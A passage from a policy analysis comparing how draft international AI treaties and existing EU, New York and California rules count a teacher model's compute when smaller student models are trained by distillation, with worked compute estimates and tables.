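Two months earlier, MIRI published a similar draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, to accompany *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. The draft uses the same three thresholds and definition of a training run, so its reporting rule also would not have applied to either example student.

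The earlier draft had looser inspection rules. It had no whitelist of techniques, and a developer could go ahead if the treaty's agency didn't respond to a report within 30 days, though the agency could extend that deadline as often as it liked. The November draft instead required written approval from both countries' inspectors. It also added the limit on chip memory. Without that limit, a developer could have trained larger student models on a private cluster of slower chips with plenty of memory.

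The earlier draft was much stricter on research. It restricted any improvement to the "methods used to create frontier models" that made models more capable or AI development more efficient. Its definition of those methods included "data generation", so it would have covered most research on improving teacher-written text, even if the gain was modest. The November draft keeps the definition, but its research article no longer refers to it and covers only significant gains in ability or dramatic savings in computation. This leaves more room for harmless research, but also for gradual improvements in distillation. The earlier draft also restricted training methods designed for consumer hardware, which would have affected attempts to make distillation work on a few ordinary graphics cards.

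The earlier draft would also have made thresholds easier to lower, because a simple majority of a 15-member council could make a change permanent and no country had a veto. The November draft gives that decision to the United States and China, whose companies have the most to lose from stricter limits.

MIRI's *Summary* of the agreement, from May 2026, lists the November thresholds unchanged and doesn't mention distillation. OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly accused Chinese companies of large-scale distillation three months earlier.

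## What other published treaty drafts say

Among the other well-known proposals, only *Keep the Future Human* mentions distillation by name. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, wrote the essay in 2023 and revised it in 2025. His rule would count the computation used to train the student, train the teacher and produce the teacher's text. But the limit is $10^{27}$ FLOP, a thousand times the MIRI draft's, so few students would come near it.

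*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, 2023, revised 2025) is the strictest draft on distillation, although it never mentions it. It would ban people from possessing or using any model that took more than $10^{24}$ FLOP to develop, which covers DeepSeek-R1 and many of the other teachers described so far.

Miotti and Wasil's draft is written as a treaty, with fourteen articles that states could sign, and so is the MIRI draft. Most of the rest are policy proposals. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) lists provisions for a "conditional AI safety treaty", under which governments would pause any model whose risks proved unacceptable. In 2024 the campaign group ControlAI published *A Narrow Path*, a plan by Miotti, Tolga Bilge and others that sets out national and international policies in three phases.

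| Proposal | Student training | Teacher inference | Teacher training | Limits on outputs or weights | Names distillation | Who could change the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues (MIRI, treaty text) | Counts | Mostly doesn't count | Doesn't count | None | No | Technical body, subject to a US or Chinese veto |
| Miotti and Wasil (treaty text) | Counts | Unclear | Unclear | No possession or use above $10^{24}$ FLOP | No | Yearly conference, later an agency |
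| Scholefield and colleagues (recommendations) | Safety institutes decide | Safety institutes decide | Safety institutes decide | Security audits only | No | Safety institutes |
| *A Narrow Path* (policy plan) | Counts | Unclear | Unclear | Possible ban on one AI teaching another | Not in its announcement | Not stated in its announcement |
| *Keep the Future Human* (policy essay) | Counts | Counts | Counts | None on copying outputs | Yes | New international agency and its members |

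### What counts toward the limit

Miotti and Wasil base their limits on the "compute required to develop" a system. Developers of systems above $10^{21}$ FLOP would have to follow safety rules such as outside audits, and systems above $10^{24}$ FLOP would be illegal.

The draft doesn't specify which computation is "required". On a narrow reading, only the runs that set the student's parameters would count. On a broader reading, training and running the teacher would also count, because the student could not have been developed without them and the draft's definition of compute covers the resources used to "train, validate, deploy, and run" AI models.

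OpenThinker3-7B, the student that Guha and colleagues trained on 1.2 million examples, would be legal on the narrow reading and illegal on the broad one. By the usual rule, pre-training its starting model, the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, took about $8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, just under the ban's threshold, and the later training added little. But Alibaba built the teacher, QwQ-32B, on the 32-billion-parameter version, which took about $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP and is above the threshold.

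DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student and s1 would be illegal on either reading of Miotti and Wasil's draft. Both started from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, and the draft sets no separate limit for post-training. Under the MIRI draft, neither developer would have had to file a report.

A drafting problem affects all these totals. Miotti and Wasil define FLOP as 32-bit operations, but developers now do most training in 16-bit or 8-bit formats. Taken literally, the definition would exclude most of the operations in a modern training run, for both teacher and student models. MIRI's earlier draft treaty, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, avoids this by converting operations to a 16-bit equivalent, or using the raw total if that is higher.

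Scholefield and colleagues would have AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, set the compute threshold and "decide how it is calculated". They call finding the best method a priority, and note that researchers disagree about whether to count only pre-training or also post-training and inference. Inference here means running the finished model, so the institutes could settle that disagreement without deciding how to treat the compute used by teacher models.

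The institutes might then count only the compute used in each model's own training, or they might follow Pistillo and Villalobos and set a lower threshold for students of large teachers. If they didn't agree on a method, the treaty's rules could cover the same student in one country but not in another.

*Urging an International AI Treaty*, an open letter, has the narrowest wording. It calls for thresholds on the compute "used to train any given AI model". "Any given AI model" more naturally means one model at a time, though a lawyer could argue that the teacher's compute was also used to train the student.

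### A rule that counts the teacher

Under Aguirre's rule, in the essay's *Appendixes*, a model's total includes every earlier calculation that could have changed the model's output if the calculation's result had been different. Training and data preparation both count. If another AI produced some of the data, everything that went into that AI counts too. The count continues back through earlier models until it reaches a point where a person made "a significant change to the input".

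Aguirre gives distillation as an example. The student's compute total includes the training of "the larger model used to provide synthetic data or other training input", and running that model counts as data preparation. The wrong solutions that DeepSeek's software discarded would presumably count too, because a different result could have put them in the dataset. Aguirre exempts trial models that people discard on their own judgement, but here a program rejected the solutions.

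For DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student, almost all of the total comes from pre-training Qwen2.5 and training R1:

$$(3.5 \times 10^{24}) + (4 \times 10^{24}) \approx 7.5 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP}$$

That is below even the $10^{25}$ FLOP at which Aguirre would require developers to report a model. The hypothetical 8-billion-parameter student with a 400-billion-parameter teacher comes to $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, so its developer would have to report it, but it would still be at less than a twenty-fifth of the limit.

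The rule would have more effect on students of the largest models. A developer could lawfully train a teacher with up to $10^{27}$ FLOP, but any student or fine-tuned copy of a teacher at that limit would exceed it. A student with two teachers would have both their totals added to its own, so nobody could lawfully train a student on two unrelated teachers that used $6 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP each, even though both teachers would be legal.

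If a teacher's training compute counts toward its student's total, the student's developer could also lose some legal protection. Aguirre proposes strict liability, meaning responsibility for harm without proof of fault, for AI that is highly capable, general and autonomous. Models trained with at most a tenth of the compute limit could be exempt. With the teacher's compute included, a small student of a teacher trained with $2 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP couldn't claim that exemption, though it might qualify for another if it were weak or had a narrow use.

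The rule's main weakness is that it ignores how much the student learned. The s1 model trained on only a thousand examples from Gemini, but its total would include all the computation Google used to train Gemini, just as if s1 had trained on a trillion tokens. Web text makes this worse because much of it now includes chatbots' answers. On a literal reading, almost every new model's total would include the computation used to train several older ones. Aguirre wants doubtful cases counted, which makes such traces harder to ignore.

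The exception for human changes has the opposite problem. If rewriting each of the teacher's answers counted as a "significant change", one person spending an hour on each could exempt 1,000 examples in about six months. Exempting DeepSeek's 800,000 examples would take about 400 people working for a year. Small, carefully chosen datasets like the one behind s1 would therefore be the easiest to exempt, even though they can be very effective.

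A developer would also need to know the teacher's compute total, which many companies don't publish. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre wants a standards organisation to write a detailed method for calculating these totals. Companies would start with quarterly estimates and eventually attach a cryptographically verified total to each model output. A student's developer could then get the teacher's total from the outputs it collected. But anyone could remove the figure by copying the text into another file, and text already in circulation doesn't have one.

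### Access to teachers

Miotti and Wasil's ban on possession and use has no exception for models that existed before the treaty, so running DeepSeek-R1 would be illegal. MIRI's draft, by contrast, lets people keep running existing models. Under Miotti and Wasil's draft, a developer could lawfully distill only from teachers trained with less than $10^{24}$ FLOP. States would find the ban hard to enforce against open-weight models.

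The ban covers models but not the text they have already generated. Downloading the OpenThoughts dataset would still be legal, but running the model that generated most of it would not. A company could also keep using text it had collected from Claude. On the narrow reading, a company could legally train a new 32-billion-parameter model on all the text Alibaba may have collected.

Miotti and Wasil mention access to outputs only in connection with emergencies. Their draft would require states to prepare plans to stop a dangerous model from spreading, for example by withdrawing API access. Without that access, anyone trying to copy a closed model could not collect more text from it.

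Some proposals would also allow a teacher much stronger than any other permitted model. *Taking control* (2023), Miotti and Wasil's companion policy paper, recommends the same $10^{24}$ cap but would let a multinational consortium build models above it, according to Scholefield and colleagues. The treaty text doesn't include that exemption, though it assigns research on "highly powerful" AI to a future agency.

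Scholefield and colleagues also describe a treaty blueprint by Bilge, which would allow only a joint international laboratory to develop models above $10^{23}$ FLOP, up to a limit of $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP. The laboratory's best model could have 250 times as much training compute as anyone else's, so developers who could query it freely might gain a great deal by distilling it. Scholefield and colleagues avoid this problem in their own treaty by allowing no exemption for an international research institute.

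Their treaty would require companies to undergo security audits, which help prevent the theft of a teacher's weights. Cloud providers would have to identify their customers and report how much computation each customer used. These reports would show a student's training if it took place in the cloud, but not the requests its developer had sent to a teacher. None of the recommended provisions limits what customers do with a model's answers.

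Another proposal, by Robert Trager and colleagues, would have an international organisation certify countries that met its standards. Certified countries would have to restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. If those products included API access, developers in uncertified countries would lose lawful access to closed teacher models.

*A Narrow Path* might restrict distillation most of all, because one of its safety conditions is "No AIs improving other AIs". ControlAI applies this to "found systems", meaning AIs produced by mathematical optimisation instead of by people writing code. Teacher and student language models would both fit that definition.

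If giving a student training text counts as improving it, the condition bans distillation at any scale. It would also ban the common practice of using one model to grade another's answers during reinforcement learning. But the condition could apply only to AIs that design or modify other AIs. A teacher that answers a question doesn't change another model. The student improves later, when a developer trains it on the answer. On-policy distillation would be harder to defend on this reading, because the teacher's scores directly determine how the student's parameters change.

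### Rules based on ability

A rule based on what a model can do covers a distilled student without anyone having to count the teacher's compute. Miotti and Wasil would ban human-level AI and superintelligence no matter how little compute they took. They define human-level AI as AI that matches people at "a wide variety of intellectual tasks", but set no test for it. The published students improved mainly at mathematics and programming, so the ban probably wouldn't cover them, though it might cover a later student with broader abilities.

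PauseAI, another campaign group, sets a threshold that includes models expected to be more capable than GPT-4, according to Scholefield and colleagues. PauseAI accepts that a model's abilities are hard to predict and that the rule may be hard to enforce. The abilities of student models should be somewhat easier to predict than those of other models, because the teacher's test results give a rough idea of what the student could learn.

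Scholefield and colleagues would have safety institutes test models during development and require a pause if the risks were unacceptable. This would apply to a dangerous student model only if it was above the compute threshold. The institutes could add other measures to the threshold, such as test scores. Without such measures, a small student of a large teacher might never be audited.

ControlAI's policy brief has a similar ambiguity. It calls for national regulators to oversee companies whose models are above "certain compute thresholds and general intelligence benchmarks". If a model has to exceed both, a small student model would not be covered, whatever its benchmark score. If exceeding either is enough, a high score would bring it under regulation.

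Aguirre bases safety rules on whether a model is strong in autonomy, generality and intelligence. A developer would have to register a model strong in two of these, and get a safety plan approved before training one strong in all three. For a general model, strong intelligence means expert-level performance across a broad range of tasks, so a student model that excelled only at mathematics might not count as strong. The developer would also have to judge the student's strengths before training it, without knowing exactly how much it would learn.

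*We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) argues for a treaty that bans superintelligent AI itself. Such a ban would apply whether or not a developer used distillation. To prevent the creation of a superintelligent student model, inspectors would still need an early warning sign, such as the developer's plans, the student's test results or the computation used.

### Who could change the rules

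States could probably add a distillation rule to Miotti and Wasil's treaty without renegotiating all of it. They would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the ban's threshold, and an international agency would later take over adjusting both limits. The draft calls its threshold definitions imperfect proxies that will change over time. States at the meeting could therefore argue that they had the power to count the teacher's computation, but the draft has no voting rule for settling a disagreement.

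The draft responds to better training methods mainly by lowering the compute thresholds. It defines "algorithmic improvement" as any method that reduces the computation needed for advanced AI, which would include distillation, but no article restricts such improvements. Lower thresholds would limit all developers, including those who had never used a teacher model.

A yearly review could also be too slow. Muennighoff and colleagues retrained s1 on R1's reasoning within weeks of R1's release. Scholefield and colleagues note Heim and Koessler's view that regulators may need to revise thresholds every couple of months. Individual states could act sooner, because Miotti and Wasil's proposal lets them add their own rules based on criteria such as benchmark scores. A state could require its developers to count their teacher models' computation, but other states wouldn't have to do the same.

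Scholefield and colleagues propose a treaty under which safety institutes could respond faster, because the institutes would control both the compute threshold and the method of calculation. But they report that China had no official institute in early 2025, only five institutions that together did similar work. China would have to decide who would represent it before the institutes could agree on how to count a teacher model's compute.

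Aguirre would have a new international agency set limits in discussion with its members. The agency could lower the limits to compensate for better algorithms, or raise them if that became safe. The counting method would be a technical standard, written first by a body such as the US standards institute NIST and later by international standards organisations. Experts could therefore correct weaknesses such as the vague exception for human changes without reopening the agreement.

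### Criticism and replies

Pistillo and Villalobos's warning about distillation concerns US and EU rules, so it isn't a direct criticism of these treaty proposals. Readers didn't mention distillation when commenting on ControlAI's announcement of *A Narrow Path*, or when discussing the conditional treaty under a summary by the Existential Risk Observatory, where Scholefield and Barten work.

The closest exchange was about the rule against AIs improving other AIs. One reader of *A Narrow Path* thought the rule would address few additional dangers and would be either too unpopular to adopt or too weak to help. ControlAI replied that limiting the rule to found systems greatly reduced its burden, because it would affect only "a very small subset of all AI activities". Another reader asked whether the definition still covered nearly all useful AI systems, including ChatGPT, and said the rule was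 "still fairly onerous" if so. No one in the discussion answered that question.

ControlAI's reply is hard to reconcile with reading the rule as a ban on distillation, because distillation is so common that banning it would affect a large part of AI development. Either the rule is narrower than its wording suggests, or it would disrupt AI development more than ControlAI implied.

Another reader thought the plan's main weakness was that monitoring large data centres can't easily stop algorithms from improving. Distillation is also hard to stop this way, since training a student model like s1 takes only a few chips. ControlAI didn't reply to this comment either.

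Scher and colleagues, who published a conference version of the MIRI agreement in July 2026, acknowledge that new development methods could make it less effective. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre cites a study in which the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold a year. If the same were true of the most capable AI, a result that took about $1.6 \times 10^{28}$ FLOP at the start would take $10^{27}$ three years later. Aguirre says governments might then need rules based on risk or ability instead of a compute cap. Counting the teacher's computation would stop developers from using distillation to get around the cap, but it wouldn't affect improvements that need no teacher.

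## How existing laws count a teacher's compute and control its outputs

Lawmakers have written rules like those Aguirre proposes, though none goes as far. The European Union counts the compute a developer uses to run a teacher, but not the compute used to train it. New York's legislature passed a bill in June 2025 that covered some students of very large models, and the state removed that clause nine months later. Both laws require developers above a threshold to document, test or report their models, but neither caps the compute they can use.

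### Running the teacher counts in the EU

The EU's AI Act has two compute thresholds. Above roughly $10^{23}$ FLOP, a model normally counts as "general-purpose" if it can generate language, and its developer must keep technical documentation and publish a summary of the training data. Above $10^{25}$ FLOP, the law presumes that the model poses a "systemic risk". The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model and reduce its risks. The Commission has had the power to fine developers since 2 August 2026.

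The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) require developers to count compute differently for each of two thresholds. For the lower threshold, they count only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates". For the higher one, they count all compute that contributed to the model's abilities, including compute used to generate synthetic data (data that a model produced). If the synthetic data isn't public, they must also count the compute used for samples they discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer who generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 must count the compute used for all 100.

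The Act therefore counts a teacher's inference compute, but only toward the higher threshold. The Commission doesn't discuss a teacher that computes probabilities for existing text instead of generating new text. The general rule should cover that case too, because the teacher's computation contributes to what the student can do.

Two exemptions matter for distillation. Developers need not count the compute behind publicly accessible synthetic data, because such data may be impossible to distinguish from other public text. They also need not count compute "used to train parent model(s) used in distillation".

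Under the exemption for public data, anyone who downloads the 1.2 million examples used to train OpenThinker3-7B does not have to count the compute that generated them. A developer might try to exclude its own teacher's inference compute from the total by publishing the teacher's text before training on it. This would give competitors the same data, which would probably deter developers more than anything in the guidelines does.

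### Does a student inherit its teacher's compute?

The law firm DLA Piper reads the guidelines more strictly. It says that anyone who distills a model trained with more than $10^{23}$ FLOP must also count the compute used to create the original, so a small student of a general-purpose model is also general-purpose. The same would apply to quantised models, which store their parameters less precisely to save memory.

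For distillation, DLA Piper's reading conflicts with the Commission's text. The text explicitly exempts parent models, and the lower threshold counts only compute that directly updates the student's parameters. The reading is better supported when the new model reuses the old one's parameters, because the Commission counts the compute used to train any existing weights that a developer builds into a model. Examples include quantised models and students made by pruning, as in NVIDIA's Minitron method.

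Suppose the 8-billion-parameter student from earlier sections starts with random parameters and trains on probabilities from the invented 400-billion-parameter teacher. About $1.7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP would count toward the higher threshold. If the developer had instead made the student by removing parts of the teacher and then distilled it, the total would be $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, about 200 times as much, and the law would presume a systemic risk.

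A company that distills its own model may also face the stricter result for another reason. The European Commission treats everything a developer does to a model after its large pre-training run as part of that model's "lifecycle", and it names distillation as one technique that makes it harder to distinguish one model from the next. On that view, a student could count as another version of its teacher, and the company would have the same duties for it. But a lifecycle begins with a large pre-training run, so a student that had its own run might count as a new model. The Commission's guidelines don't settle this, even for a company that keeps a large teacher private and sells only the student.

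The third draft of the EU's code of practice for AI developers listed distillation among the ways to make a "safely derived model", according to *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry paper filed in the German parliament's lobby register. The developer of such a model could skip much of the safety work if the original model had already undergone it and the new one was no more capable. This exemption would make little sense unless some distilled models counted as systemic-risk models.

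Someone who modifies another company's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For Alibaba's 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, that limit is about $1.2 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP. DeepSeek used at most $2.5 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP, about a five-hundredth of the limit, to turn that model into its best-known student. Even training the Qwen model on all the text Alibaba reportedly collected from Claude would stay below the limit.

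The Commission expects few modifications to qualify at present. DLA Piper doubts that a third is the right threshold, because it has seen fine-tuning on fairly small datasets quickly change what a model can do. The s1 results, which came from fine-tuning on a thousand examples, support that doubt.

### Can developers trace generated text?

The industry paper asked the Commission to exclude the compute used to generate synthetic data from the count. It argued that this compute has no direct connection to the final training mix, since developers rarely use a whole generated dataset, and that isolating the compute behind the part they do use would be "technically infeasible".

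This objection is weaker than it looks because the Commission doesn't ask developers to isolate that part. They also count the discarded samples, so they need to record how much the teacher ran, not what happened to each sentence it generated. DeepSeek evidently kept such a record, since it reported the chip-hours it used to create its students' data.

Precision also matters little at the EU's threshold, because even the higher of the two estimates of DeepSeek's teacher inference is less than 0.2% of $10^{25}$ FLOP. A developer could count the compute for every token its teacher ever produced. If the total stayed under the threshold, the developer would not need to trace which tokens were used to train the student.

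The objection has more force where the guidelines make a distinction that is hard to apply. A developer must count samples it rejected while building a dataset, but not failed experiments in data generation "whose results are discarded". If a company generates a trillion tokens for an experiment and later puts 5% of them in its training mix, it isn't clear whether the other 95% are rejected samples or part of a failed experiment. With the 400-billion-parameter teacher, generating all the tokens takes $8 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, and generating the 5% takes $4 \times 10^{22}$. Both figures are small beside $10^{25}$, but under a treaty with a cap of $10^{24}$, the first would use 80% of the limit and the second 4%.

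Developers who buy data or collect it from a rival's model have a harder problem, because they may not know the teacher's size or how many answers the seller threw away. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025), the draft from April, allowed "reasonable estimates" in such cases, provided that developers documented their method. It did not include the exemptions for public data and parent models. The final version has no separate rule for other people's data and accepts any method that is accurate to within 30%. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions, lists the error margin and the public-data exemption among the changes.

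### New York's distillation clause

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, included some distilled models among the "frontier models" it regulated. The definition covered any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations at a compute cost above $100 million. It also covered any model "produced by applying knowledge distillation to a frontier model" of that kind, if the student's own compute cost exceeded $5 million.

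The bill defined knowledge distillation as a supervised learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". This definition covers training on either the larger model's probabilities or its written text. The bill defined compute cost as the cost of the final training run at average US cloud prices, so the cost of running the teacher didn't count.

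Under this clause, the teacher's compute determined whether the law could apply to a student, but legislators didn't add it to the student's total. This avoided most of the measurement problems, because a regulator would have had to know only that the teacher's compute exceeded $10^{26}$ operations and that the student's run cost more than $5 million.

That price is high for a student. At $2 per chip-hour, the rate DeepSeek assumes, $5 million buys 2.5 million hours. If H100 chips ran at 40% of their rated speed, that would come to

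$$(2.5 \times 10^{6}) \times 3600 \times (4 \times 10^{14}) \approx 3.6 \times 10^{24} \text{ FLOP},$$

which is more than three times the MIRI draft's cap. On the same assumptions, the 8-billion-parameter student costs about $13,000 to train and DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student at most $3,500. The clause would have missed both by a factor of several hundred or more.

In *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*, the journalist Issie Lapowsky writes that legislators wanted DeepSeek, which reportedly trained its models on a larger model's outputs, to remain subject to New York's rules. The $5 million threshold is just below the $5.6 million that DeepSeek had published as its training cost, though this may be a coincidence.

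As written, the clause would probably not have covered DeepSeek. Epoch AI's rough guess for the training compute of OpenAI's o1, the obvious teacher for R1, is $4 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP, below the $10^{26}$ the clause required of a teacher. The bill's duties also applied only to a "large developer", which had to have spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A company whose only frontier models were students costing $5.6 million each would have had to train 18 of them to pass that threshold.

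The definition created more grounds for legal dispute. On-policy distillation uses the teacher's scores much as reinforcement learning uses rewards, so a developer might deny that it was "supervised". A regulator might not be able to prove that a closed teacher was larger than its student. A student that matched its teacher only in mathematics might not count as having "similar" capabilities.

The clause therefore most clearly affected large developers that distilled their own frontier models into cheaper products. Pistillo and Villalobos describe this loophole, and the clause would have dealt with the expensive cases reasonably well.

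### Why New York dropped it

Industry groups opposed the bill before it passed. The AI Alliance (2025), an association of open-source developers, told legislators that duties on companies that "build AI derived from frontier models" would discourage open releases and deprive start-ups of the models they depend on. It also called training FLOP a bad measure of risk, because smaller and more efficient models were already competing with the largest ones. The second argument is in tension with the first, because if small models can rival large ones, a rule based only on the student's training compute will miss more of them, and a distillation clause is one way to cover them.

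In December 2025 Governor Kathy Hochul proposed replacing the whole bill with the text of California's SB 53, Lapowsky reported. "They just let China off the hook," one of Lapowsky's anonymous sources said about the loss of the distillation clause. That overstates what the clause would have done, given the $100 million test. Another source suspected that an industry-funded campaign group had frightened the governor. Hochul's spokesperson replied that donations had no effect on government decisions.

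Hochul signed the bill that month after lawmakers agreed to amend it. She explained publicly that the law would build on California's and create "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Tech:NYC (2025), the state's technology lobby, welcomed the change as a step away from a patchwork of state rules. These reasons concern the law as a whole, and neither the governor nor the lobby argued against regulating distilled models as such, so the clause seems to have been dropped because California had no equivalent.

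Hochul signed the amendment on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) lists the other provisions that the amendment removed along with the distillation clause, including a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

### California's rule and the federal bills

California's SB 53, which has applied since January 2026, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, as amended, now define a frontier model in almost the same way. Under the RAISE Act, it is a model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, including the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other "material modifications". The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) confirms that both states count compute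 cumulatively.

The definition counts the pre-training of a student's starting model, but not the teacher's training or, on its natural reading, the teacher's inference. DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student would have a total of about $3.5 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, nearly all of it from Alibaba's training run, instead of $2 \times 10^{21}$ without pre-training. The larger total is still far below the threshold, but including pre-training is a sensible way to count, and the MIRI draft has no similar provision.

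It isn't clear who would be responsible for a student built on a starting model above the threshold. Cooley advises companies that fine-tune frontier models to check whether the law applies to them. But the law defines a "frontier developer" as someone who "has used, or intends to use" computing power above the threshold to train the model, which seems to exclude a company that spends a few thousand dollars improving someone else's model. The heaviest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, so a small company with a very capable student would avoid those regardless.

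Congress could override both states. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would regulate frontier models nationally, with a developer's safety measures judged by whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, the act would displace state rules on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, and the sponsor's summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law. If this version passed, a state that revived New York's distillation clause in a transparency law might be unable to enforce the clause. The commentary adds that the bill has no severability clause, so the ban on state rules could survive even if a court struck down the federal duties meant to replace them.

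The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with listed "precursor" traits, Reason magazine reported in November. A student model with one of those traits would presumably be illegal however little compute its training used. The bill has not become law, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

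### One student under each rule

The table applies these rules to the 8-billion-parameter student, which trains from scratch on 200 billion tokens with the 400-billion-parameter teacher.

| Rule | What counts | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, lower threshold | Compute that directly updates the student | $9.6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP | Below $10^{23}$ |
| EU, lower threshold, if the teacher runs during training and counts | Student training and teacher inference | $1.7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP | Above $10^{23}$ |
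| EU, higher threshold, private data | Student training and teacher inference | $1.7 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP | Below $10^{25}$ |
| EU, higher threshold, public data | Student training | $9.6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP | Below $10^{25}$ |
| DLA Piper's reading | Student training and teacher training | $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP | Above both EU thresholds |
| New York's 2025 clause | Cost of the student's final run, if the teacher is above $10^{26}$ | about $13,000 | Not covered |
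| New York as amended, and SB 53 | Student training | $9.6 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP | Below $10^{26}$ |

The second row exists because the Commission's phrase about parameter updates is ambiguous in the same way as the MIRI draft's definition of a training run. The student could count as a general-purpose model if the teacher computed its probabilities during the student's training, but not if the developer stored them beforehand.

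Counting the teacher's inference can also put a small student over the higher threshold if it trains on enough tokens. With this teacher, the 8-billion-parameter student would reach $10^{25}$ FLOP after about 12 trillion tokens, a third of what Alibaba used to pre-train its Qwen3 model of the same size. The rule could therefore affect a company that distilled from a large teacher throughout pre-training.

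### Shared, combined and unknown teachers

No existing law adds the teacher's training compute to the student's total, partly for practical reasons. One teacher can have hundreds of students. Including the teacher's $3.6 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP in the totals of 100 students would add $3.6 \times 10^{27}$ FLOP across them, although the developer trained the teacher only once.

If 100 students are distilled from one teacher, adding the teacher's full compute to each student's total counts the same operations 100 times. That would be a problem for a treaty that gave each country a yearly compute budget, but not for a limit on individual models, because each student benefited from the whole teacher.

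Dividing the teacher's compute among its students would be worse, because a developer could bring every student under a $10^{24}$ FLOP cap by making enough of them. With 40 students, each would be assigned $9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP of the teacher's compute, even if 39 of them were tiny models that nobody ever used.

When a student has several teachers, adding up the teachers' compute can count the same training run twice. DeepSeek's students learned from R1 and from data made for DeepSeek-V3, and DeepSeek built both of those models on the same base model. Adding the two teachers' totals would count that base model's pre-training twice and nearly double the figure. A better rule would have the developer list every training run behind the student and count each run once. That works if the teachers' owners disclose how they built their models, which owners of closed models seldom do.

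A copier may not know how large its teacher is. If a closed model uses between 20 and 400 billion parameters per token, running it on 200 billion tokens takes between $8 \times 10^{21}$ and $1.6 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, so the copier could not honestly estimate the compute to within the Commission's 30% margin. When companies modify a model without knowing its training compute, the Commission gives them a fixed figure to use instead. A treaty could similarly set a high default for unidentified teachers, which developers could lower with evidence. Lawful customers would then have a reason to ask for the actual figure, and companies that sell access would have a reason to publish it.

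### Controlling outputs

None of these laws forbids training on a model's answers. The original RAISE Act came closest to addressing large-scale copying. It required developers to describe how they tested whether a model could "be used to create another frontier model" in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. They also had to report "unauthorized use of a frontier model" within 72 hours if it was evidence of such an increased risk. A campaign like those Anthropic described could have required a report if the copier was building something dangerous.

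New York's amended law has no such duty. It defines a critical safety incident as theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control that causes death or injury, or a model deceiving its developer in a way that raises catastrophic risk. Collecting millions of a model's answers fits none of these. The amendments therefore removed both the distillation clause and a possible source of official records on copying.

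EU rules may discourage some restrictions on outputs. Developers of open-source models below the systemic-risk level are exempt from some of the paperwork, but only if their licence lets people use the model freely. The Commission allows the licence to require users to credit the developer or share under the same terms, and to set narrow limits on dangerous uses. A developer that imposed a general ban on using outputs to train other models would probably lose the exemption.

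The United States has a stronger tool in export controls, which can restrict who uses the teacher. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used them to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July, as Lawfare described in October. The withdrawal stopped copiers from collecting new text from those models, but it also cut off paying customers.

Sanctions on foreign companies that train on American models' outputs would target the copier instead. A government could cut such a company off from chips, banks or customers without measuring any computation, but it would need convincing evidence of copying. A rule against fraudulent access would also not cover lawful distillation. If the United States and China both joined a treaty, neither would accept letting the other alone decide who had copied whom.

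### What a treaty could borrow

The EU's rule for counting teacher inference is the most useful model for a treaty. It includes the compute used to generate rejected samples, so a developer can't hide most of the compute by keeping only the best answers. The Commission also counts every operation equally regardless of numerical precision, which would fix the definition in Miotti and Wasil's draft. Its rule on reused weights would add the compute used to pre-train a student's starting model to the student's total.

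New York's clause instead sets a stricter limit for a student whose teacher is large, so nobody has to add up the teacher's compute. A treaty using this design would need a limit much lower than $5 million. It would also have to drop the conditions that the teacher be larger and the student similarly capable, since both are likely to cause disputes that an inspector couldn't settle.

A 30% error in reported compute is tolerable under the EU rules because the consequence is more paperwork and the developer can argue its case. Under a treaty with a $10^{24}$ FLOP cap, a developer who reported $9 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP might have used $1.17 \times 10^{24}$, which would be illegal. The treaty would need a tighter margin of error or a buffer below the cap.

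The EU can also correct for a bad compute count by judging the model itself. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, the Commission may designate a model below $10^{25}$ FLOP as a systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. That would cover a very capable student whatever its compute. A treaty could include the same power, but two rival governments might find it much harder than a single regulator to agree that a model qualified.

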